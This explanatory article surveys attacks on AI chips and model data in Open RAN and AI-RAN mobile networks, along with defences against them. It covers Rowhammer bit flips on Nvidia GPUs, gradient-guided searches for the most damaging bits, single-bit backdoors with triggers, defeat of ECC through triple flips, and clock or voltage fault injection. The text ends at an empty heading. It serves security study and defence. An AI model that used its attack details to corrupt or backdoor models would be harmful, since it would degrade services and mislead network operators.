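# Attacks on AI Chips and Their Data in Communication Networks

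## AI chips in communication networks and where attackers can reach them

Attacks on AI chips and their data are attempts to make a machine-learning model misbehave by tampering with the processor that runs it or with the data it is trained on or takes as input. In communication networks, the targets are models that help operate the network by allocating radio capacity, steering traffic between cells or detecting intrusions. A network that uses such models to make or inform operating decisions is called an AI-aided network. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that runs neural networks. It may be a graphics processing unit (GPU), a neural processing unit, or a suitably configured field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip whose circuits the owner can rewire after manufacture by loading a configuration file.

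In 2022 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); The role of hardware in security of AI*, a report whose scope included hardware weaknesses that can amplify attacks on AI. Since then, equipment makers have begun to put GPUs into base stations.

### From a phone's measurement to a radio command

A phone may be within range of two cells, A and B, where a cell is the area that one base-station radio serves. Suppose cell A has the stronger signal but is crowded. A neural network running on the network's controller can determine whether the phone stays on A or moves to B, a step called a handover.

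The phone measures the strength of both signals and reports the figures to its base station. The base station adds its own figures, such as the share of each cell's capacity already in use, and passes them all to the controller. These figures are called key performance measurements (KPMs). An application on the controller scales them to a common range and arranges them in a list for the model, which gives each cell a score. The application picks the cell with the higher score and sends a request to the base station, which orders the phone to switch.

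Suppose a much simplified model multiplies signal strength by 1.5 and load by −1.0, then adds the results. Cell A, with a signal of 0.8 and a load of 0.9, gets 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. Cell B, with a signal of 0.6 and a load of 0.3, gets 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the phone moves to B.

The numbers 1.5 and −1.0 are weights, the learned values that determine what a neural network computes. An attacker who changes the load weight from −1.0 to 0 raises the scores to 1.2 for A and 0.9 for B, and the phone stays in the crowded cell. A false report that puts A's load at 0.4 also keeps this phone there, because A then scores 0.8, but it affects only the decisions that use it. The altered weight distorts the choice for every phone until someone reloads the model.

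Real networks arrange many such sums in layers. Each unit in a layer computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x values are its inputs, the w values its weights, b a learned offset, and f a simple function such as one that replaces negative results with zero. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

A training algorithm sets the model's weights. It goes through past examples, compares the model's output for each with the right answer, called the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For handovers, the label might be the cell that gave a phone the best data rate. Someone who can alter the labels can therefore alter the weights without going near the chip. Once training ends, the operator installs the finished weights, and each use of the model on new measurements is called inference.

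### How a chip runs the model

For a whole layer, the sums above are the same as multiplying a table of weights (a matrix) by a list of inputs (a vector). An AI chip contains many arithmetic units that do these multiplications and additions in parallel. The weights usually do not fit on the chip. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, an MIT-led survey by Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), describes the common arrangement, in which a separate main memory (DRAM) holds the weights and intermediate results, and a smaller, faster memory on the chip (SRAM) serves as a buffer.

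The computer copies a weight from a file into main memory, and a set of wires called the bus carries it to the chip. There it is held in the buffer until an arithmetic unit multiplies it by an input and adds the product to a running total. The weight is a pattern of binary digits at every point along this path, so a bit flip, the change of one digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, can turn it into a different number. A disturbance during the addition can also corrupt the total, even when the weight and input were both correct.

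Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of AI in open radio networks, *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*, that moving the coefficients from memory to a separate compute unit uses energy each time. They also observe that neural inference and massive MIMO both use matrix-vector multiplication. In massive MIMO, a base station uses a large array of antennas to serve many users at once. The shared multiplication is one reason a chip built for neural networks is also useful for radio processing.

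### Open RAN and its controller

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio to the core, the operator's central systems. Operators traditionally bought each base station as a closed product from one vendor, with that vendor's optimisation algorithms built into its software. Open RAN (O-RAN) splits the base station into components that several vendors can supply and connects them through open interfaces. Five operators, including AT&T, China Mobile and Deutsche Telekom, launched the O-RAN Alliance in 2018 to specify those interfaces.

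The handover model above would run on the RAN Intelligent Controller, or RIC, which has two tiers. The slower tier works over seconds or longer, training models, analyzing trends across many cells and issuing policies, for instance on how to balance load. The faster tier typically acts within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. It hosts applications called xApps, which apply a policy to current measurements and can select the handover target for an individual user. An interface named E2 carries KPMs up to this tier and control requests down to the radio nodes. The base station itself makes decisions that are needed in less than 10 milliseconds, such as which phone may transmit in the next time slot.

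An xApp need not come from the company that made the radio equipment. Operators like xApps largely for this reason, but it also means more people could do harm, since the application, the model, the controller and the radio may each have a different supplier. Chih-Lin I and colleagues note that the operator must then verify the environment in which the model runs and identify which version is in use after an update or a rollback.

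DISH in the United States built a new 5G network on Open RAN, and Vodafone introduced it into an existing one. The controllers are at an earlier stage of deployment, and the same review describes RICs as hosting applications in operator laboratories and research testbeds. Testbed experiments on xApps therefore resemble current practice fairly closely, but they do not show what an attack would do to a large commercial network.

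### AI-RAN and how far deployment has come

An AI-RAN is a radio access network whose computers, usually with GPUs, run both radio processing and AI workloads. It overlaps with Open RAN but does not depend on the RIC. An operator can use AI to tune a radio network that has no GPUs, and can rent out spare capacity on AI-RAN servers for work unrelated to running the network, such as analysing video.

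Most public activity centres on the American chip maker Nvidia and the Finnish equipment maker Nokia. Nvidia supplies a base-station computer, the Aerial RAN Computer (ARC), and Nokia supplies 5G software that runs on it. Nvidia described its trials at an event in Berlin in October 2026. According to Telecompaper's *Nvidia updates on AI-RAN telco projects at Berlin event*, the operator T-Mobile US had made what Nvidia calls the world's first live AI-RAN call, from a site in Bellevue, Washington. 凤凰网's *打电话、传数据，还能跑AI，英伟达联手诺基亚改造通信网络* (2026), a fuller account in Chinese, adds that the call ran on T-Mobile's commercial network, with commercially available ARC servers, a massive MIMO radio and ordinary smartphones.

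In a field test over 5G spectrum, the Finnish operator Elisa used a single ARC platform to handle voice calls, mobile data and video analysis at the same time. This trial is the more relevant one for security because it put telephone service and an unrelated AI application on one machine.

Larger steps are due in 2027. BT plans a trial in Birmingham on the live network of its mobile brand EE, according to Telecompaper's *BT plans live trial of AI-RAN on EE network in 2027*. Deutsche Telekom has validated the Nokia and Nvidia platform in laboratories in Bonn and Oulu and intends to start field trials the same year. Nokia scheduled pilots for late 2026 and commercial availability for 2027, according to Converge Digest. Nvidia says nearly 20 operators have publicly announced work with its and Nokia's products.

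Newer reports fit that timetable. Telecompaper's *Bell Canada and Nokia complete AI-RAN 5G call on commercial network* describes video and audio calls in Toronto through Bell's commercial core. Evertiq's *Nokia och Nvidia testar AI-RAN för fysisk AI på T-Mobiles nät* (2026) describes a stadium in Los Angeles where the same infrastructure now serves mobile connections, image analysis and autonomous robots. All of these remain trials, and the claims to be first come from the companies involved. In late 2026, a small number of sites have GPUs in their base stations.

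The GPU model matters because results on one chip or memory type do not automatically carry over to another. T-Mobile's *NVIDIA, T‑Mobile and Partners Integrate Physical AI Applications on AI-RAN-Ready Infrastructure* (2026), a joint release with Nvidia, lists the RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition for cell sites, where power is scarce, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition for mobile switching offices, the larger buildings that serve many sites. The server versions that Nvidia announced in Berlin also use the RTX PRO 6000. An intruder could probably reach a computer in person more easily at a cell site than in a switching office, where its failure would affect more subscribers.

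The same release lists outside developers piloting video-analysis software on T-Mobile's edge network for tasks such as timing traffic lights and inspecting power lines. T-Mobile did not say whether those programs share GPUs with the radio software. If they do, an attacker might get onto the machine as a paying customer or through a flaw in a customer's program.

AI in the radio network does not depend on GPUs, however. Ericsson (2026) announced in May that it and T-Mobile had moved a neural-network scheduler into large-scale commercial trials on live traffic. The model predicts changing radio conditions and runs on Ericsson's own base-station hardware. Judged by its use on live traffic, the scheduler is at least as advanced as the GPU trials, and an attack that works only on GPU memory would not affect it.

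### Six levels of attack

An attacker can intervene at several points between the training data and the radio command. The table groups these points by the part of the system that the attacker changes.

| Attack level | What the attacker changes | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The circuits of the chip, by adding a malicious one (a hardware trojan) | A chip designer, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, or the factory |
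| Stored weights | Bits of the model in a file, in memory or on the bus | Another program on the same computer, an intruder with administrator rights, or a person with access to the board |
| Running computation | Voltage, clock signal or intermediate results while the chip works | A person at the site, or another customer on a shared chip |
| Configuration | The file that wires an FPGA, or the settings that decide which jobs a chip runs | An intruder in the management system, a supplier of updates, or another customer on a shared FPGA |
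| Training data | Past measurements or their labels | A phone user whose reports enter the records, a data supplier, or an insider |
| Live inputs | KPMs or radio signals that the finished model reads | The owner of a modified phone, the operator of a nearby transmitter, or the author of a malicious xApp |

The repair depends on which level was attacked. If someone altered the model's weights in memory, the operator can reload a clean copy. After data poisoning, the corruption of training examples or labels, the saved copy contains the same fault, so the operator has to retrain the model. A trojan in the silicon survives both reloading and retraining, and the surest remedy is to replace the chip.

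Lee and colleagues sort hardware-level adversaries by how much of the machine they can reach. The weakest can reach only the parts outside the chip, mainly the main memory and the bus. With physical access, they can flip stored bits with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse, or alter traffic on the bus. Rowhammer can flip bits without physical access. It repeatedly activates the rows physically adjacent to a row of memory, which needs only a program on the same machine, and researchers have adapted it to GPU memory. Some designs place the memory inside the chip's package, which rules out tampering with the bus, so some security analyses treat that memory as trusted. RTX graphics cards carry their memory on the circuit board beside the processor, so that reasoning does not apply to them.

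A second kind of adversary reaches the structures on the chip. This attacker briefly disturbs the power supply or the clock so that circuits miss their timing and return wrong results, which is a form of fault injection. The attacker does not always need physical access to the machine. Lee and colleagues cite demonstrations in which the attacker was another user of the same remote FPGA, or exploited a software interface meant for monitoring power.

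The remaining adversary adds a trojan during design or manufacture, before the operator receives the chip. Chip makers buy circuit blocks from third parties and send designs to outside factories, which gives many people access to a product. Ordinary testing may miss a trojan designed to act only rarely.

The survey deals mainly with specialised inference chips and takes part of its evidence from general processors, so it shows which kinds of attack are possible but not how easily each would work on a given base-station GPU. An intruder who controls the host computer, the ordinary processor that hands work to the accelerator, may be able to reach the model's data without a hardware attack. Hardware attacks matter mainly when they give an attacker something that simpler access would not, such as a way across the boundary between two customers sharing a machine. Corrupting training data or live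 inputs requires no access to the hardware and falls outside the survey's three classes.

### Three kinds of damage

An attack at any of these levels may make the model less robust, meaning here that it gives wrong outputs under conditions where it should give right ones. A mild example is the phone that stays in crowded cell A, and a more serious one is an intrusion detector that labels an attack as normal traffic. In Lee and colleagues' terms, lost robustness is a failure of integrity, the assurance that inputs, weights and computation are authentic and correct.

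Lost service, which security engineers call a loss of availability, means delay, outage or wasted capacity. Even correct answers from the model may arrive too late to use. For example, a handover decision that takes several seconds is of little value to a phone in a moving car. Deadlines inside the base station are much tighter, and some radio computations must finish in under a millisecond. An attacker might therefore do harm on a shared AI-RAN server just by keeping the chip busy.

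Lost interpretability is harder to notice. Operators can use explanation tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. In the example, a sound tool would report that A's heavy load caused the handover to B. If an attacker makes the tool report signal strength instead, the phone still moves to the right cell, but an engineer investigating the decision learns the wrong reason and may adjust the wrong setting. The usual security categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability include no separate category for this damage, and checking only the model's decisions would not detect it.

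## Flipping bits in a model's stored weights

In the handover example, the load weight of −1.0 lowers the score of a crowded cell. Flipping the bit that stores the minus sign changes the weight to +1.0. Cell A then scores 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 and cell B scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the model now sends phones to the more crowded cell.

Unlike that two-weight model, real models have thousands to billions of weights, and most bit flips in them do no noticeable harm. An attacker therefore has to find the few bits that matter and then flip them in memory.

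### How far one flip can move a weight

GPUs often store weights in 16-bit floating point (FP16), a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent and ten give a fraction. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

The weight 0.5 equals 2⁻¹, so its exponent field contains 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the last fraction bit instead would change 0.5 by less than 0.0005.

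Most trained weights lie between −1 and 1. In that range the top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 65,536. The product of the corrupted weight and its input then outweighs all the other terms in the sum, and the error spreads through the later layers.

Operators often shrink a model by quantisation, which replaces each weight with a small integer and a scale factor that many weights share. In the usual 8-bit format, the bits stand for −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer +5 is 00000101, and flipping its first bit gives −128 + 5 = −123. With a scale of 0.01, the weight moves from 0.05 to −1.23, the largest change a single flip can make. In a sum of several hundred products, such a change often makes no difference to the result, so an attack on quantised weights usually needs several well-chosen flips.

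Sanghyun Hong and colleagues had found the same contrast in 2019. Their attacker flipped bits without knowing where the flips landed, and still degraded an image classifier with 32-bit floating-point weights, because many of those weights had a vulnerable top exponent bit. No such weights remained after quantisation to 8 bits, according to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026). The same paper shows that quantisation protects a model much less than this result suggested.

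### Searching for the worst bits

Adnan Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan published the standard search method, progressive bit search, in 2019. It uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. The attacker raises the loss by using its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training uses the same gradient to lower the loss.

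Suppose the gradient for the weight +5 above is −0.2, so that lowering the weight raises the loss. Setting the top bit lowers the weight by 1.28, and the estimated rise in loss is 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.256. The same calculation for the other bits gives much smaller numbers, and some of those flips would improve the model. In *Bit-Flip Fault Attack*, Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao (2025) treat a bit as a candidate for flipping if it is 0 and its gradient is positive, or if it is 1 and its gradient is negative.

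The gradient is the slope at the weight's current value, but a flip changes the weight by a large amount, so the estimate can be badly off. The search therefore tests each of its best candidates by flipping the bit, running the model on a batch of examples, recording the loss and restoring the bit. After trying the leading candidates in each layer, it keeps the most harmful flip and repeats the procedure on the damaged model.

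The 2019 experiment used a quantised version of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that flipping 13 of the model's 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Thirteen random flips would almost certainly have had no noticeable effect.

Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao applied a similar search to graph neural networks, which take a set of linked items as input. A single flip in the last layer of one such model, GraphSAGE, reduced its accuracy by 17% on a standard set of linked scientific papers. The model used 32-bit floating-point weights, so one flip could change a weight by a large amount. The result is somewhat relevant to communication networks because cells and their neighbours also form a graph, but the researchers did not test a model that ran a communication network.

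To compute the gradient for this search, the attacker needs the model's exact weights and some test data. If the operator retrains the model on recent measurements, the list of bits goes out of date. The attack also works only if every bit on the list can be physically flipped in the memory that holds it.

### Rowhammer as a physical effect

Main memory stores each bit as electric charge in one of many tiny cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory regularly refreshes every row, at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the type on many graphics cards. Reading any part of a row requires activating the whole row, and each activation slightly disturbs the physically adjacent rows and speeds up their leakage. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, the weakest cells in the adjacent rows lose so much charge that their bits change.

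The attacker's program reads only its own memory, so normal access controls, which stop one program from writing to another's data, do not prevent the damage.

Newer memory packs its cells more tightly and is easier to disturb. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite thresholds of about 139,000 activations for older DDR3 computer memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for a low-power type used in mobile devices. On the graphics cards they tested, the typical threshold was about 11,000.

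Memory makers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. Those circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have bypassed them on DDR4, DDR5 and GDDR6.

Manufacturing differences determine which cells are weak, so every memory chip has its own pattern. An attacker has to locate weak cells and then get the victim's weights stored in them. Whether an attack is practical depends largely on the number of weak cells, because an attack that requires flipping thirteen specific bits fails if the attacker can flip only two of them in the available memory.

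### Attacks that need no data or weights

Several groups have tried to reduce what an attacker must know about the victim's weights. B3FA, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, recovers part of the weights by observing memory and guesses the rest. Invisible Hands ranks the weights of a public language model with the same design as the victim's and flips the corresponding bits in the victim's model. Both attacks still require flipping particular bits.

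Abumandour and colleagues' own attack, CoarseHammer, avoids this by targeting the numbers that a quantised model stores at higher precision than 8 bits. The model usually keeps its biases, the offsets b in the formula for a unit, as 32-bit integers, and language models use floating point for the numbers that rescale each layer's values. Engineers leave these numbers at high precision to preserve accuracy, since they take up little space.

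Flipping bit k of a 32-bit bias changes the bias by 2^k times its scale whatever its value, so the attacker does not need to know that value. For most of the higher bits, a single flip does serious damage. In ResNet-18, one random flip cut accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points when it hit a high-precision number and by a median of zero when it hit a quantised weight.

An attacker who can use any of these bits is also much more likely to find a weak cell in the right place. Let p be the probability that a given cell is weak, m the number of memory pages the attacker has examined and T the average number of target bits on each page that holds any. The chance of landing at least one useful flip is

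1 − (1 − p)^(mT)

An attacker who needs r exact bits, spread over r pages, succeeds with a probability of about (mp/r)^r, where m is the number of memory pages examined and p is the fraction of cells that are weak. Assuming one weak cell per hundred million and 1 gigabyte of examined memory, Abumandour and colleagues calculated a 0.26% chance of hitting one exact bit. For 28 exact bits, a typical number for a search-based attack on a small classifier, the chance is around 2 in 10¹¹³. CoarseHammer has at least a 95% chance of landing one or more flips on each of the six image and speech models.

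They then ran the attack against ten models on an Intel server with DDR4 memory, without access to the model files. With 32 attacked pages, the accuracy of nine models fell to within 0.3 percentage points of random guessing. The tenth, ResNet-50, dropped from 96.1% to 13.4%, compared with 11.2% for random guessing. An attack took 24 to 32 seconds and crashed the victim's program in fewer than 3% of runs.

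Further training did not reliably repair the damage. In a simulation with 50 more rounds of training and up to four bit flips per round, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 16.4%.

The attacker still has to know the model's design, run a program on the same computer and influence where the operating system places the victim's data. The demonstration used an ordinary processor's memory, so it applies more directly to a network controller running on a standard server than to a GPU in a base station.

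One result suggests that small models may be more vulnerable than large ones. The speech model in the set has 22,600 parameters, and high-precision numbers make up 9.7% of its bits, a far greater share than in the larger models. Random bit flips across the whole model reduced its accuracy to chance in a third of runs. A handover or scheduling model that must answer within milliseconds is likely to be small too.

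### Backdoors from a single flip

An attacker may prefer to keep the model working but give it a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An intrusion detector with a backdoor would catch ordinary attacks but label any traffic carrying the trigger as normal. Its operator would see no fall in accuracy on test data.

Attackers usually plant backdoors during training. Earlier methods for adding one to a finished model had to flip tens or hundreds of bits at once. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) reduced that to a single bit in a full-precision model. The flip strengthens one connection that leads to the output the attacker wants. Ordinary inputs rarely activate that connection strongly, so the model behaves much as before. The attacker then computes a trigger that activates it strongly.

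On four sets of images, including traffic signs, the backdoor worked in 99.6% of attempts on average, and normal accuracy fell by 0.06%. A second paper from the same year, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, extended the idea to quantised models, with an average success rate of 98.9% and no loss of normal accuracy.

These attacks require more knowledge than CoarseHammer, because the attacker must know the weights to choose the bit and design the trigger. The experiments in both papers used images, where the attacker controls every pixel. A model in a communication network may take in numbers that a base station has averaged over many phones, and a trigger would have to work even after that averaging.

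### Bit flips in GPU memory

Until 2025 it was unclear whether Rowhammer would work on separate graphics cards. Their memory takes up to four times as long to respond as a CPU's, which limits how quickly a program can activate a row, and Nvidia does not publish how it arranges addresses in that memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on such a card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory.

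The team examined four banks, the blocks into which a memory chip divides its rows, and found eight bit flips. Hu and colleagues took roughly 30 hours to repeat the method. The original experiment assumed that the attacker and victim took turns on one GPU, as some cloud services allow, and that error correction was off. One flip in the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. The team tested five well-known classifiers, and a single flip reduced the accuracy of each to below 1%.

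A result from one card couldn't show how common the problem was. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and produced bit flips in 16 of the 17 RTX A6000s but in none of the eight RTX 6000 Adas. The names are similar, but the A6000 is from Nvidia's Ampere generation and the RTX 6000 Ada is from the next one.

The vulnerable cards had 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte, averaging 1,032, so a buyer cannot infer one card's risk from another of the same model. The 2025 method averaged 44 flips per gigabyte on the same cards. On the card Hu and colleagues studied most closely, 347 of 379 flips turned a 0 into a 1, the direction that makes a small floating-point weight very large.

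In *GeForge*, Wan also tested a cheaper gaming card, the RTX 3060. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports totals of 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on an A6000.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, raised the counts sharply by disturbing the target rows up to 6.6 times as intensely as the 2025 attack had. With error correction off, they measured about 72,800 flips per gigabyte on an RTX A4000, 75,000 on an A4500, 114,500 on an A6000 and 377,600 on an A5000. The strongest published attack on DDR4 memory reaches about 550,000 flips per gigabyte, so the gap between graphics cards and ordinary memory has narrowed considerably.

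The paper's headline figure, up to 500 times as many flips as GDDRHammer, compares the A5000 with an A6000. Between A6000 cards the ratio is about 150, and part of that may come from differences between individual cards. Even so, the time needed to find a usable flip on an A6000 has fallen from most of a day to under a minute. The team planned to release its attack code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

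The same flips can also give an attacker control of the host computer, as these later papers and a related attack called GPUBreach showed.

### Why error correction fails at three flips

After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits beside the data. The version on these cards corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. Lin and colleagues infer from their tests that each block contains 16 bytes of data.

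Suppose a simple error-correcting code stores a 0 as 0000 and a 1 as 1111, and the memory circuit treats every other pattern as an error. If the circuit reads 0001, the nearest valid pattern is 0000, so it corrects the single flip. If it reads 0011, both valid patterns are two flips away, so it can report an error but cannot repair it. If three bits of 0000 flip and it reads 0111, the nearest valid pattern is 1111, so it changes the remaining 0 to a 1 and returns the wrong value without warning.

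Real codes are far more efficient but have the same weakness. Any two valid patterns differ in at least four places, so three flips can bring the data within one flip of a different valid pattern. Lin and colleagues observed one triple flip with ECC on, and the GPU flipped a fourth bit and logged a corrected error.

At the new rates, two flips sometimes fall in the same block, which almost never happened when flips were rare. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte blocks across the four cards. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

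The team could test ECC itself only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers turn it on. In four of the card's memory banks, about 1% of its memory, they recorded 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. The Next Web reported that the attack had defeated ECC on all four cards, a claim the paper does not make.

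The uncorrectable errors occurred about once an hour, and each one stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues assumed a repair time of 0.3 hours, taken from a study of large GPU systems, and calculated that an attacker could keep such a machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The card marked itself as defective after the ninth error in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to reach.

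For an operator, ECC largely turns a hidden fault into a visible one. A radio site that stops every hour is a serious problem, but engineers will notice it, whereas they might never trace a few poor handovers to a changed weight. Silent corruption is still possible, but it was rare in this test, and a random triple flip would also have to land in a number that matters to do harm.

### Which GPUs have shown flips

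| GPU | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | Flips in all four studies; 16 of 17 cards in the largest | Lin and colleagues (GPUHammer), Hu and colleagues, Wan, Lin and colleagues (GPUThor) |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | Flips | Lin and colleagues (GPUThor) |
| RTX 3060 | Flips | Wan |
| RTX 3080, A100 | None | Lin and colleagues (GPUHammer) |
| RTX 6000 Ada | None on eight cards | Hu and colleagues |
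| RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090, and Ada workstation cards from the 2000 to the 6000 | None | Lin and colleagues (GPUThor) |

A result of "none" means that one method failed on the cards available. The RTX A6000 looked highly resistant in 2025, when researchers found eight flips across four banks. A year later, researchers found more than 57,000 across four banks of the same model. Lin and colleagues suggest that the unaffected cards may have different protective circuits that a more refined attack could defeat, or may not be vulnerable.

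The table does not include the RTX PRO 4500 and 6000 Blackwell cards that T-Mobile and Nvidia have named for AI-RAN sites. Those cards use a newer memory, GDDR7, which has a further layer of error correction inside the memory chip. GPUHammer predicts that this layer would hide single flips on another GDDR7 card, the RTX 5090, but warns that several flips at once might get through, as they have on DDR5. As of late 2026, these studies had published no evidence that Rowhammer works on the GPUs going into base stations, and offered only an argument that it might not.

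### Defences and what they cost

ECC is the easiest protection to add, because the affected workstation cards already support it. Lin and colleagues report in GPUHammer that ECC takes up 6.25% of an A6000's memory and slows machine-learning inference by up to 10%. Hu and colleagues note that cards with GDDR6 normally ship with it turned off. ECC stops all the attacks before GPUThor and makes GPUThor much harder to use without being noticed, so the lost memory and speed seem acceptable on any machine that runs other people's programs.

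Nvidia no longer presents ECC as sufficient. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among researchers, summarised Nvidia's August guidance. Nvidia advises combining ECC with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. It also recommends watching for corrected errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing which users share a GPU.

Monitoring takes little effort and should catch a clumsy attacker, since thousands of corrected errors normally come before a multi-bit flip the attacker can use. But GPUThor found that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. An administrator who checks it once a week could miss the attack.

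Keeping untrusted programs off the GPU removes the opportunity for attack. Rowhammer is therefore much less of a threat to an operator that runs only its own radio software on a card than to one that rents out spare capacity. If an operator invests in GPUs in order to share them, software can separate different users' data within memory. Abumandour and colleagues cite two such designs for ordinary computers. One places unused guard rows around every row of data and can use up to 50% of the memory, while the other, Citadel, uses 7.2% on average. Nobody has yet measured the overhead of these designs on GPUs. Better counters inside the memory chips would address the cause, but they require new hardware.

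#### Checking the weights

A weight checksum is a short number computed from a group of weights. The software stores it when it loads the model and recomputes it at intervals. If the two values differ, the software reloads a clean copy. This works regardless of how the bits changed, and it can expose a backdoor that has no effect on ordinary inputs.

Existing defenses save time by checking only the parts that a gradient-based search would attack. RADAR protects the most significant bits of 8-bit weights. HASHTAG checks the most sensitive layers, and NeuroPots adds decoy weights to attract the search. Abumandour and colleagues point out that CoarseHammer avoids all three because it attacks biases and similar numbers instead.

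Closing the gap seems to require little extra checking. In the six image and speech models, high-precision numbers make up between 0.2% and 9.7% of the stored bits, so a scheme that already covers every weight would have at most about a tenth more data to check. Deciding how often to run the check is harder. If it runs every minute, a corrupted model could make bad decisions for up to a minute. Running it before every decision means rereading the entire model each time, and a controller with a deadline of 10 milliseconds may not have time for that.

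Checksums on weights also fail to protect the surrounding software. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped a bit in the code library that performs the model's arithmetic. The known defences failed because they check only the model, and its weights were unchanged. An operator would also need to check the program in memory.

#### Limiting the range of values

Range limits apply to the values that pass between layers. An engineer records the largest value each layer produces on normal data, and the software cuts off anything above it. A weight of 32,768 in a floating-point model would produce the kind of extreme value that these limits remove.

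Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger, a method that sets such limits, to six quantised models, and CoarseHammer succeeded just as often. In 91% of layers, Ranger's limits were the ends of the 8-bit range, where integer arithmetic already cuts values off. A corrupted bias holds its output at the maximum for every input, which is within the limit. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the rate stayed at 96.8% or higher on the other five models.

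They also tested Aegis, which adds extra exits to a network and takes each answer from a randomly chosen one, so that damage to one layer affects only some answers. With Aegis, the attack needed a median of six flips on ResNet-18 instead of four. Most of the targeted biases sit near the start of the network, where nearly every exit depends on them.

#### Monitors on the chip

Rahaman and colleagues propose building the monitor into the accelerator. Their design, BARE-AI, uses small counters to record statistics for each layer during inference, such as the share of outputs that are zero and how widely the values spread. A small classifier on the chip compares these with the normal pattern. If it detects an attack, the system identifies the layers whose statistics have shifted most and moves suspicious weights in each one back towards that layer's usual values.

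The monitor's detection accuracy reached 98% at best on vision models and ranged from 74% to 95% on language models. Repair almost fully restored the vision models but only partly restored the language models. In a circuit design for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, the defence added less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to the time per inference, or 6% in a lighter setting. These overheads stay the same however many bits the attacker flips, whereas ECC needs more check bits for each additional error it corrects.

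The slowdown is thus about the same as for ECC, but an operator can turn on ECC today and would have to buy a new chip to get BARE-AI. False alarms could also be a problem in a network. If a monitor ran once a second and 1% of its checks on a healthy model went wrong, engineers would receive 864 false alarms a day. Such a monitor may also miss single-flip backdoors, since they barely change the model's behaviour until the trigger appears. A checksum detects the changed bit whether or not the trigger has appeared, and it can run on existing hardware.

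## Disturbing a chip while it computes

Unlike Rowhammer, which leaves a weight changed, fault injection can make the chip get a single calculation wrong while the weights in memory stay correct. A controller might multiply cell A's load by the right weight, −1.0, and still get the wrong product because the supply voltage dipped for a few billionths of a second. The next calculation is correct, and a checksum on the weights does not detect the error. To do lasting harm, an attacker has to repeat the disturbance, time it to hit an important decision, or make a persistent change to something on the chip.

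### Missing the clock's deadline

A chip works in steps that a clock sets. At each tick, small storage circuits called registers pass their values into a block of logic, such as a multiplier, and at the next tick another register stores the result. The stored result is reliable only if

t_logic + t_setup ≤ T

where t_logic is the time the signal needs to pass through the logic, t_setup is the short time for which it must hold steady before the tick, and T is the time between ticks.

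At 200 MHz, the clock period T is 5 nanoseconds. Suppose a multiplier needs 4.6 nanoseconds in all. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, and if a dip slows them by 10%, the multiplier needs 5.06 nanoseconds and the register stores a value that has not finished changing. An attacker who controls the clock can cause the same error at normal voltage by sending one tick early, 4.5 nanoseconds after the previous one.

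In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) fed 10,000 random inputs to multipliers on an FPGA while lowering the voltage. Some wrong outputs were the correct answer to the previous input, because the new answer had not arrived in time. Others had no clear pattern.

In electromagnetic fault injection, an attacker holds a small coil over the chip and sends a short pulse through it. The pulse induces currents in the chip's wiring, which can delay signals or flip a bit in a register or on-chip memory. A laser can also cause faults by freeing electric charge where it hits the silicon. It can target much smaller areas than a coil, but the attacker usually has to remove the chip's packaging first. Software can sometimes cause faults too. On some Nvidia GPUs, a program that controls the power settings can select a voltage too low for the clock speed.

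### From a wrong product to a wrong decision

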